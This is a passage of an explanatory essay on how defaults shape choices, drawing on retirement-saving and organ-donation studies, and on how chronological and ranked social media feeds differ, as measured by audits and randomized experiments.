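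This comparison is narrower than any in the reading example. If the false messages about friends raised the reader's share of politics from 33% to 35%, only those 2 points would count, not the rest of the recommender's influence. Even then, a change in taste is not obviously a decision, and a little extra political reading is unlikely to be significant harm. The ban would apply more clearly if the messages tricked her into, say, sending her savings to a fraudulent campaign.

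Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It omits the phrase about decisions people would not otherwise have taken, but it still refers to materially distorting their behavior, which implies some idea of how they would behave without the distortion.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes them as non-binding but likely to persuade authorities and courts. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24*, the Commission interprets the prohibited practices broadly and says applying Article 5 requires case-by-case assessment. A regulator who accuses a news app of manipulation would therefore have to argue for a particular account of what the app's readers would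 otherwise have done, and the company could argue for a different one.

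## How defaults change what people choose: field data and trials

Regulators and companies rarely know what people would have chosen under a different default. But sometimes an employer or a government changes a default without changing the options, and researchers can compare people who first faced the choice just before the change with people who faced it just after. The default effect is the difference between the two groups in the share who end up with a given option. Some of the best measurements of it come from retirement saving in the United States.

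### Automatic enrollment at one company

Until April 1998, employees of a large health care and insurance company had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join its 401(k) plan, an American retirement account run by the employer and funded from employees' wages. From then on, the company enrolled all new hires unless they declined. It put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious investment with low returns.

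*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared people hired in the year before a company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan with people hired in the year after. When each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, 37% of the first group and 86% of the second were participating. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, which could have confused the comparison. Madrian and Shea therefore compared two groups of earlier hires who had not been automatically enrolled, only one of which had benefited from the shorter wait. After 15 to 27 months, 48.7% of one group and 49.4% of the other had joined, so the waiting period hardly mattered.

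The new default narrowed the gaps between groups of employees. Participation rose from 22% to 81% among Black employees and from 43% to 88% among white employees. The gap between the pay bands with the lowest and highest participation shrank from about 55 percentage points to 15.

Automatic enrollment at 3% probably led some people to save less. Average contributions among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%, mostly because the plan now included people who would otherwise not have joined. But 65% of the new hires contributed 3%, compared with the roughly 53% expected if those people were the whole explanation. The extra 12% would apparently have joined anyway and picked a different rate, and before the change most participants picked 6% or more. Multiplying participation by the average contribution gives a saving rate of about 2.7% of pay across all employees hired before the change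 and 3.8% across those hired after it, so a 49-point rise in participation raised saving by about one point.

Of the new hires, 61% kept all three defaults: joining, the 3% rate and the money market fund. Only 1% of the staff hired earlier had chosen that combination.

### Organ donation

In a 2003 study of consent to organ donation, the behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be a donor, 42% chose to become one, compared with 82% who stayed donors when that was the default. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% of them agreed to donate.

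Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In countries where people had to register as organ donors, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) had done so. In countries that presumed consent, between 86% (Sweden) and nearly 100% (Austria) counted as donors.

Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent psychologists misread the chart of these figures. He quotes Dan Ariely, who says it shows the percentage of people "willing to donate" their organs. For the countries with presumed consent, it actually shows the percentage who have not registered an objection, including people who have never heard of the register.

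The gap in actual donations is much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%, after allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities. In most countries, families can refuse donation whatever the register shows. A willing donor's organs can also be used only if a hospital identifies the donor in time and has a surgical team ready. For this reason, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges governments to invest in transplant services as well.

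Comparing countries is a weak way to isolate the effect of a presumed-consent law, which treats people as organ donors unless they opt out. In a panel of 22 countries over ten years, those with presumed consent had higher donation rates even after adjustments. But countries that adopt such a law may differ in other ways, including how seriously they take transplantation. Following the same country before and after a switch avoids part of this problem. Dallacker and colleagues (2024) did this for five countries in *Opt-Out Defaults Do Not Increase Organ Donation Rates* and found no increase. Defaults clearly change what a donor register contains, but the evidence that they change the number of transplants is mixed.

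### Why people stay with a default

Effort is the most obvious explanation for why people keep defaults. To leave one, they have to decide what they want instead, and they may also have to find a form. New hires at the company Madrian and Shea studied could choose any whole-number contribution rate from 1% to 15% and divide the money among nine funds, so deciding was probably harder than the paperwork. In the organ donation experiment, the default had a large effect even though changing the answer took one mouse click.

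People may also stick with a default because they aren't paying attention. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2022) discusses research on people who stay with the same plan, often a health insurance plan, when a better one is available. They behave as if switching would cost them thousands of dollars. When researchers account for the many people who never looked at the alternatives, the estimated cost falls to hundreds.

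People may also keep a default because they put off the decision. Among automatically enrolled participants, the share with the default contribution and fund fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months, as people gradually got around to changing them. Madrian and Shea doubt that these employees were also putting off leaving the plan, because the roughly 15% who left did so in their first month and participation then stayed about the same.

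People can take a default as advice. Madrian and Shea found good evidence of this among employees hired before the company introduced automatic enrollment, who always had to sign up themselves. Those who joined the plan after the company began enrolling new hires were much more likely to pick the default money market fund than those who had joined before. They had to choose a fund themselves, so neither effort nor inattention explains the difference. Goldin and Reck, who later reanalyzed the company's data, note that employees not subject to automatic enrollment did not move toward the default 3% contribution rate. Employees may have taken the defaults as advice about where to invest but not about how much.

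Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is another possible explanation. Employees already in the plan would see leaving as a loss of retirement savings, while those outside it would see joining as a loss of take-home pay. Madrian and Shea mention a similar case in car insurance. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper policy with a limited right. Only 20% of policies had the full right in New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default. The difference may have arisen because New Jersey drivers saw the full right as something to buy and Pennsylvania drivers saw it as something to give up, but effort and inattention would produce the same pattern.

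Field data rarely separate the possible explanations for why defaults affect choices. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tried to do so in Afghanistan by randomly assigning employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50 cents to every dollar they saved. Further experiments pointed mainly to the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save and to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits.

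### The size of the effect across studies

In a review of earlier research, Laibson, Madrian, Choi and co-authors found that automatic enrollment raised participation in retirement plans by 26 to 91 percentage points. That range is too wide for any one company's result to represent the effect of defaults in general.

Other reviews combine studies from many fields and report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average *d* of 0.68. If half of people would pick an option without the default, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 75%. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) covered a much broader set of techniques, including reminders and clearer labels as well as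 defaults, and found an average *d* of 0.43, which would raise the share from half to about two-thirds.

Journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, so averages of published studies tend to be too high. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data from *The Effectiveness of Nudging* with a method that tries to correct for this, and the average effect fell to 0.04. An effect of that size would raise the share from half to less than 52%. For the group of techniques that includes defaults, however, the paper found the evidence inconclusive rather than negative.

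The correction relies on a statistical model of which studies go unpublished, and an average over such different techniques doesn't describe any of them very well. The correction is a good reason to distrust a large effect from a small experiment. It gives much less reason to doubt that participation more than doubled at the company Madrian and Shea studied, because that finding comes from payroll records, which unpublished studies wouldn't change.

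### What remains after a few years

Madrian and Shea themselves suspected that the first results overstated the benefits of automatic enrollment. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes a passage in which they mention simulations where, within a few years, automatic enrollment leads to lower total savings than a plan employees must join themselves, because so many people stay at a low default contribution rate.

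People who start outside a plan tend to join later. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows that participation among workers hired before automatic enrollment rose from about 25% in the first month to 80% by the twentieth. The measured effect of the default would therefore be very different at one month than at twenty.

*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) uses data from more than 100 American retirement plans and a representative panel of British workers. After 12 months, automatic enrollment had produced the familiar large gains in participation and contributions. By 36 months, the average increase in savings was modest, partly because people who had not been automatically enrolled were contributing more to make up for their late start. Automatic enrollment still made savings considerably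 less unequal, so the default had a lasting effect on who saved.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, also followed what happens to the money when people change jobs. They studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the savings that remained when she left the company. They assumed that her next employer would have the same kind of plan and that she would behave the same way there.

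The method behind the early studies, which extrapolates from the first year, gives an average effect of 2.6% of income at these companies. The full calculation gives 0.6%. Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the difference:

- Employees who had to join for themselves raised their contributions faster than those whom the company had enrolled.
- Many people refused the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. An influential earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%.
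- Many left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.
- When people left, 42% of the money in their accounts was paid out as cash.

Early withdrawals weaken the policy among the people it seems to help most, those who would not otherwise have saved. Suppose a default adds $1,200 to such a person's account, and she takes the money out when she changes jobs a year later. She appears as a success in the first year's data, but she retires with nothing extra and may have paid a tax penalty for withdrawing early.

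The sample included only nine companies, and acceptance of automatic increases was higher, at around 60%, among clients of Vanguard, a large investment firm. When Choi and colleagues assumed Vanguard's figures, the estimated effect of introducing both policies together rose from 0.8% of income to 1.1%, still well below the estimate from the early method.

### Requiring people to choose

An employer could instead set no default and require every new hire to decide, a design called active choice. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) found that active choice raised initial enrollment in a 401(k) plan by 28 percentage points compared with an opt-in system. Employees' saving three months after they were hired resembled saving after 30 months under opt-in. This suggests that many people who don't join an opt-in plan are putting off the decision rather than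 unwilling to join.

In the organ donation experiment, 79% of people agreed to donate when there was no default, close to the 82% who did under presumed consent. If active choice is the neutral standard, opt-in appears to be the policy that distorts people's choices. But active choice is an imperfect standard because some people have no answer ready. When Virginia asked people to choose whether to donate, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A system still needs a rule for these people if it accepts "undecided" as an answer, and if it makes them pick yes or no, their answers may not reflect a real preference.

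Forcing a choice also has costs. In Goldin and Reck's model, a person stays with the default unless a better option is worth more to her than the apparent cost of leaving:

she opts out only if *u*(best option) − *u*(default) > *γ*

Here *u* is the value of an option to her, and *γ* is whatever cost would explain her behavior. Goldin and Reck call it an "as-if" cost because it may not be real. Comparing funds might actually take her a whole weekend, she might wrongly expect it to, or she might never have thought about the question. *π* is the share of *γ* that would actually make her worse off if she had to choose.

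Suppose the best plan is worth $300 more to an employee than the default, but she keeps the default because she behaves as if opting out would cost her $500. If her employer makes her choose, she gains $300 and bears whatever part of the $500 is a real cost. If 10% of it is real, she ends up $250 better off. If all of it is real, she ends up $200 worse off. In both cases, she would have kept the default if her employer had not made her choose.

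People for whom the default was already right gain nothing from choosing but still bear the cost. If a company has 100 such employees and 100 others who would each gain $300 from choosing, requiring everyone to choose is worthwhile overall only if the real cost of choosing averages less than $150 per person.

The burden of having to choose would probably fall unevenly. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 74% of new hires earning less than $20,000 kept all the defaults, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. Lower-paid staff would therefore make up a large share of the people deciding for the first time. Some would benefit, especially if they had been putting the decision off. Others would have to pick among nine funds without knowing what a fund is. Carroll and colleagues conclude that active choice is best when people procrastinate a lot and want very different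 things, and that a default is better when many of them understand little about finance.

Goldin and Reck used data on contributions to one company's 401(k) plan to calculate how the best policy depends on how much of the apparent cost of opting out is real. If less than 8% is real, or about $160 for the median employee, the best policy is to get people to choose, either by removing the default or by setting one so unattractive that people leave it (a penalty default). Above 8%, the best policy is the default that the fewest people leave, which at this company was the contribution rate that earned the employer's full match. If the cost is mostly real, forcing everyone to choose is the worst policy.

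Those figures imply an apparent switching cost of about $2,000 for the median employee. Choukhmane estimates around $250, because his model lets people who don't enroll now make up for it later, so waiting costs them less. These estimates of *γ* differ by a factor of about eight, and economists can't infer *π* from choice data.

### Inferring preferences from two defaults

If behavior under one default can't be trusted, behavior under two defaults may still reveal something. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much. Suppose 40% of employees enroll in a plan under opt-in and 80% under opt-out. Nobody needs to observe the same employee under both rules, provided that four conditions hold:

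1. What people prefer doesn't depend on which option is the default.
2. The people under each default are alike, as they would be if chance had assigned them.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults really prefers it.
4. Nobody acts against a default out of contrariness.

The 40% who enroll under opt-in are going against the default, so they would also enroll under opt-out. For the same reason, the 20% who decline under opt-out would also stay out under opt-in. The remaining 40% end up with whatever the employer presets.

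| Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | Enrolled | 40% |
| Not enrolled | Not enrolled | 20% |
| Not enrolled | Enrolled | 40% |
| Enrolled | Not enrolled | 0%, by the fourth condition |

Goldin and Reck call people in the first two rows consistent. If *E*₀ is the share who enroll under opt-in and *E*₁ the share under opt-out, then

share of consistent choosers who want to enroll = *E*₀ / (*E*₀ + 1 − *E*₁)

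Among employees who don't follow the default, the share who want to enroll is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds. The share among all employees is also two-thirds only if default-followers are equally likely to want to enroll. If a share *p* of the default-followers want to enroll, the share of all employees who do is 0.4 + 0.4*p*.

| Default-followers who want to enroll | All employees who want to enroll |
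|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| A quarter | 50% |
| Two-thirds | 67% |
| All | 80% |

Every row is compatible with the two enrollment rates. Without the fourth condition, up to 20% of employees could be contrary, enrolling only when the default is not to enroll, and the share who want to enroll could fall in an even wider range, from 20% to 100%.

Goldin and Reck used data from the company Madrian and Shea studied, where 49.1% of employees enrolled under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out. By the same reasoning, 63.2% would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those wanted to enroll. Anywhere from none to all of the other 36.8% could have wanted to enroll, so the share of all employees who wanted to could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%.

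Goldin and Reck narrow this range by adding assumptions. If default-followers want the same things as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, about 71% of them want to enroll, as do about 75% of all employees. If people instead follow the default mainly because the decision matters little to them, the figures are 56% and 69%. Both results suggest that a majority wanted to be in the plan, which gives some support to automatic enrollment. But each result depends on a theory about why people follow defaults, and the enrollment figures fit both theories.

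The third condition is also open to question. An employee who gives too much weight to spending now may stay out of the plan under either default and regret it at 70, but the method counts her as preferring not to save. The first condition fails if employees reasonably take the default as information about which option is good for them, and Madrian and Shea's evidence on funds suggests that some did.

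Experiments can reveal more about some of the default-followers. Suppose an employer gives a random half of its staff an hour with a financial adviser. Without the adviser, 40% enroll under opt-in and 80% under opt-out. With the adviser, 45% and 65% do. The adviser therefore raises the share of consistent choosers from 60% to 80%, and the share who enroll under either default from 40% to 45%. So of the 20% of employees who stopped following the default, a quarter want to enroll, compared with two-thirds of those who never followed it. The possible range for the share of all employees who want to enroll narrows from 40–80% to 45–65%.

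This test works only if the adviser helps people act on their preferences without changing them. An adviser who favors saving would bias the result. A fifth of the employees also still take whatever default they get.

### Choosing for people who would accept either

People who follow any default enroll when their employer enrolls them and stay out when it doesn't, and neither outcome is better evidence of what they want. We therefore can't tell from enrollment figures which default is right for them. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of how many such people there are.

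In the example, choosing the default that the fewest people leave would mean enrolling everyone by default, since 20% opt out when enrolled and 40% opt in when not. Bernheim (2020) finds that weighted versions of this rule are approximately the best policy when the designer and the people choosing agree about the value of the options. The rule reduces paperwork and matches what more of the consistent choosers want. But default-followers keep whichever default they are given, so the rule decides whether they are enrolled based on other people's choices.

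Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, worked out the best default under several theories of why people stay with defaults. Their results varied with the theory, but two defaults did fairly well: the highest contribution that the employer matches and, contrary to the usual advice, zero. Goldin and Reck argue that the best default looks stable across theories mainly when policies that push people to choose for themselves are excluded. When those policies are allowed, the best policy depends on how much of the apparent burden of opting out is real.

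Somebody therefore has to make a value judgment. Choukhmane finds that automatic enrollment improves welfare if the policymaker is paternalistic or cares strongly about redistribution. An employer that enrolls people automatically might believe that a comfortable retirement matters more than spending now, or that helping the lowest-paid is worth some inconvenience to everyone else. These are respectable reasons, but many people reject them, so the default has no neutral justification.

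The same reasoning applies to a platform where 80% of users keep a newest-first feed when it is the default. If 70% also keep an engagement-based ranking when that is the default, then at least half of the users would keep whichever one they were given. The platform has to decide on other grounds what to show the users who would keep either feed. It can learn a good deal about the others from what they switch to.

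## What a chronological feed shows: audits and simulations

A newest-first feed divides users' attention among the accounts they follow, and it heavily favors some of those accounts. It can still look like the natural choice for users who would keep whichever feed they were given, because it requires no guess about what they like.

### How newest first divides attention

Suppose a woman follows a news site that posts 40 times a day and nine friends who each post once. Her chronological feed has 49 posts a day, 82% from the news site and 2% from each friend. If the feed showed one post per account instead, each account would get 10%. Neither rule depends on the content of the posts, but the first gives equal weight to posts and the second to accounts. A random draw for dinner involves a similar choice, since it can give equal chances to restaurants or to their owners.

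These shares hold only if she reads everything. If she opens the app at 18:00 and reads ten posts, timing matters too. The news site posts every 36 minutes, so about 18 of its posts sit above anything a friend wrote at 7:00, and she doesn't reach the friend's post. A friend who posts at 17:50 is at or near the top. A chronological feed therefore favors accounts that post often and when readers are online. It also favors accounts that already have followers, since an account she doesn't follow can reach her only if someone she follows reposts it.

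Real follow lists are similarly lopsided. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used a browser extension to record what Twitter (now X) showed 463 volunteers. The most active 10% of the accounts a volunteer followed wrote more than half of the posts from followed accounts. Someone who read a chronological feed to the end would see posts in those proportions.

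People can also exploit a simple rule like chronological order, as Dean Eckles, an MIT professor who had worked at Facebook and was a consultant to Twitter, told US senators in December 2021. His written testimony, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Disrupting Dangerous Algorithms* (2023), describes a leaked analysis of a Facebook test that gave some users a chronological feed. Those users saw far more spam and far more posts of the kind people share and then delete, and they hid many more posts. Eckles cautioned that some of these effects might fade as users left groups or removed friends.

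### What amplification is measured against

Researchers who study feeds often report amplification, which is how much more often a ranking shows some content than a chosen comparison feed does. In its simplest form,

amplification = (share of the ranked feed ÷ share of the comparison feed) − 1

Suppose the platform replaces the woman's chronological feed with a ranking that gives 8 of the first 20 places to the news site and 12 to her friends.

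| | Share of ranked feed | Amplification compared with newest first | Amplification compared with one post per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site | 40% | −51% | +300% |
| Average friend | 6.7% | +227% | −33% |

The ranking halves or quadruples the news site's share, depending on the comparison. A site complaining of suppression would cite the first comparison, and a rival accusing the platform of favoring big publishers would cite the second.

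Eckles told the senators that "often it is unclear there is a single, simple baseline algorithm". A photo app built around friends can sort posts from followed accounts by time, but TikTok and YouTube have no obvious default order. He warned that a law measuring amplification from one fixed baseline could lead to absurd conclusions about them.

Bouchaud and his co-authors compared their volunteers' feeds with everything the followed accounts had published over about two weeks, rather than with a chronological feed. Three-quarters of the posts in the volunteers' feeds were less than 12 hours old, and the researchers considered this preference for recent posts "an arbitrary heuristic" whose effects they wanted to measure. Relative to the two-week baseline, Twitter on average amplified posts from the quietest accounts by 162% and reduced those from accounts with more than ten posts a day by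 22%. The ranking also concentrated attention, with the 10% of accounts that Twitter showed most often supplying more than 70% of the posts that volunteers saw from people they followed.

This comparison is also incomplete, because Bouchaud and colleagues found no neutral baseline for the posts from accounts that the volunteers didn't follow, which made up about 37% of the feeds.

### Twitter's holdout group

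The largest audit used Twitter's own experiment. When the company introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given politician or party between April and August 2020. An amplification of 50% means a user with the ranked feed was 50% more likely to see such a tweet.

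The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries. In six of them, the ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in the United Kingdom. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

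Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they measured politicians individually. This result can differ from the result for whole parties because politicians in the same party can reach the same users. Suppose two parties have two politicians each. In the chronological group, each politician reaches 100 users, with no overlap. In an equally large group with ranking, each reaches 200, so every politician's amplification is 100%. If one party's politicians reach the same 200 users under ranking, the party still reaches 200 people, and its amplification is zero. If the other party's politicians reach different users, that party reaches 400, and its amplification is 100%. Whether the ranking favored the right therefore depends on whether one measures parties or individual politicians, even when the comparison feed is the same.

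Audit results also depend on how outlets are labeled. Huszár and colleagues sorted American news outlets using two published ratings of media bias. Under one, the ranking algorithm amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. Under the other, it amplified left-wing partisan outlets noticeably less than the rest.

The two groups also shared one network, so people with chronological feeds saw posts that others had found through the ranking and passed on. This probably made the measured differences smaller. Eckles raised a bigger problem with using the study to predict what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. Politicians' staff had adapted their posting to the ranking and would adapt to its absence, for example by posting more often, so he thought some key results might disappear or reverse. The study is also dated, because Twitter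 has since changed its owner, name and ranking system.

### Which tweets people said they wanted

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. They then rated all the tweets in random order.

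The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, much like Cohen's *d*. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would put the average ranked tweet above about 59% of the chronological ones.

| What users rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
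| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. The angry political posts in the ranked feed therefore did not simply reflect what users said they wanted. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and rating twenty tweets in a survey differs from scrolling past them.

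Bouchaud and colleagues compared Twitter feeds with everything the accounts a user followed had published, rather than with a chronological feed, and also found that Twitter amplified toxic and emotional tweets. Because the finding about emotion holds under both baselines, it deserves more trust than one that changes sign when the baseline changes.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated. They scored a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, then kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

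With twenty tweets and only three possible scores, ties are hard to avoid, and the researchers first broke them at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side. The tie-break acted as a default for tweets the users had no preference between.

### The same data, account by account

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed these feeds to see which accounts gained and lost reach. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account. Centralization, which is higher when a few accounts reach far more people than the rest, was 0.24 for the chronological feed and 0.46 for the ranked one.

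Much of the difference came from Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier. His tweets appeared in 94 participants' chronological feeds and 179 participants' ranked feeds. The Associated Press fell from 52 participants' chronological feeds to 12 ranked feeds, and The New York Times fell from 56 to 23. The data contain more chronological posts than ranked ones, so most accounts would be expected to reach fewer participants in the ranked feeds. Overall, the number of pairings between a participant and an account in their feed was about 45% lower in the ranked feeds, compared with 77% lower for the Associated Press and 59% for the Times. One likely reason is that news organizations post all day, which gives them more chances to appear near the top of a chronological feed.

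Right-leaning accounts gained from the ranking, but the advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues adjusted for how much conflict an account's tweets stirred up, whether Twitter had verified it, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach after the same adjustments. The study didn't randomly assign these characteristics to accounts, so it can't show what caused the patterns.

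Participants' chronological feeds were more politically sorted than their ranked feeds, so people on the same side were more likely to see the same accounts. The ranking brought in accounts that people had not chosen. For Democrats, right-leaning accounts made up about twice the share that their follow lists would predict. Whether a reader counts this in the ranking's favor may depend on whether she places more value on exposure to opponents or on control over her own feed.

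### Language-model agents as test users

Audits with real users are slow and expensive, and researchers can't change a volunteer's age to see how the platform responds. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used language models instead. For 24 days from the US election of November 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by a model instructed to act as one of 14 kinds of American. The agents read posts in both the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. They could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on, but they wrote nothing.

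Compared with the chronological feed, the ranking amplified toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed right-leaning agents fewer of them. The researchers also changed the age, gender or location on some profiles while keeping the agents' instructions the same. This made little difference on average, but it shifted what some kinds of user saw, and the direction of the shift varied between them.

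The agents are more flexible than older test accounts, which follow a fixed script, but they may not behave like the people they imitate. Morosini and colleagues argue that any oddities cancel out when they compare two accounts with the same instructions. That argument works well for the tests of age, gender and location, but less well for the comparison between feeds, because a ranking adapts to what a user does. If an agent likes angry posts more often than a real person would, its ranked feed will probably fill up with them. The agents could also follow authors they had just been shown, so the ranking could influence their chronological feeds too.

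Auditors also need to check that a "chronological" feed is actually chronological. X now also ranks its "Following" feed, and the blogger Zvi explains in *Twitter Thoughts For You* that users must select "Sort by Recent" to see the newest posts first. A researcher who didn't change that setting would be comparing two ranked feeds.

### When the follow list is already biased

A chronological feed takes the list of followed accounts as given. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich (2023) argue that this can hide favoritism, because platforms influence whom people follow through search results, suggested accounts and earlier rankings. They demonstrate it with a simulation of 100 accounts:

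1. In each round, every account posts a random number that stands for its current interests.
2. The ranking shows each user the posts closest to her own number, but gives a favored group of accounts an undeserved boost.
3. Users follow each account they are shown with a probability of 5%.
4. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich count how often the favored accounts appear in the ranked feed and divide by how often they appear in a chronological feed.

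When the ranking was fair for the first 50 rounds and then gave some accounts a large boost, those accounts appeared about four times as often in the ranked feed as in the chronological one. When the ranking had boosted them equally from the start, this ratio showed no amplification, however large the boost was, because users had already followed the favored accounts in large numbers and the chronological feed was just as skewed. When the platform had favored the accounts strongly and then reduced the boost, the ratio fell below one, so they appeared to be disadvantaged even though they still had an unfair advantage.

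The simulated users all have the same range of interests and follow accounts at random, so the result shows how a measurement can miss a bias but doesn't estimate the size of that bias on any real platform. The problem is probably smaller in Twitter's holdout group, whose members had never had a ranked feed, although other parts of the platform could still influence whom they followed.

People's reactions to what they see complicate the comparison further. Eckles gives the example of a relative who posts about fishing and about politics you dislike. A ranked feed might show you the fishing and hide most of the politics, which looks like a filter bubble compared with a chronological feed. But the chronological feed might show you so much of the politics that you unfollow the relative, and you would then see fewer opposing views than the ranked feed would have shown you. Audits that compare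 two feeds at one moment would miss this effect.

An audit can therefore show how two feeds differ and by how much, but not which one is undistorted, because that depends on whom people would have followed and what others would have posted on a platform with a different history.

Lum and Lazovich suggest doing without a baseline for some purposes. To measure exposure to harmful content, a platform can count how many people see it, whichever feed they use. To check for unfair attention, it can measure how unequally views are spread between groups of authors, and track readers' satisfaction so that it doesn't equalize attention by showing people posts they dislike. Someone still has to decide which content is harmful and which groups to compare, but those decisions are easier to see and dispute than the ones behind a follow list.

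## What a chronological feed does to its users: randomized experiments

Audits show what different feeds contain, but not whether a feed changes what its users think or do. Comparing users who chose different feeds doesn't show this either, because people who pick a chronological feed differ from people who don't. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random and surveying the users afterwards. Four large experiments did this between 2020 and 2025, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

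### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment during the 2020 US election with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They recruited around 40,000 volunteers through invitations in people's feeds, according to *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). For three months, one group kept the platform's default ranking and the other saw the newest posts first.

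People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, with increases of about 15% and 69% respectively on Facebook. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

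Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on people's political knowledge, how far apart their views on issues were, or how much more they disliked the other party than their own (affective polarization). The chronological feed was therefore far from neutral in what it showed people, even though the study detected no effect on what they believed.

Two of the project's leaders, Stroud and Tucker, said in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed, but suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already existed for years, and that people also get information elsewhere. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, drew a stronger conclusion. He said the research showed that the company's algorithms have "no detectable impact on polarisation, political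 attitudes or beliefs", according to Graham (2024), in *Is big tech harming society?*. But an experiment that takes a ranking away from people who have used it for years tests the effect of removing it, and the ranking could have changed their views long before the study began.

### A comparison feed that changed during the study

The ranked feed in this experiment also changed partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, and that the 2023 paper didn't report them. The changes were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so for part of that time the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranking.

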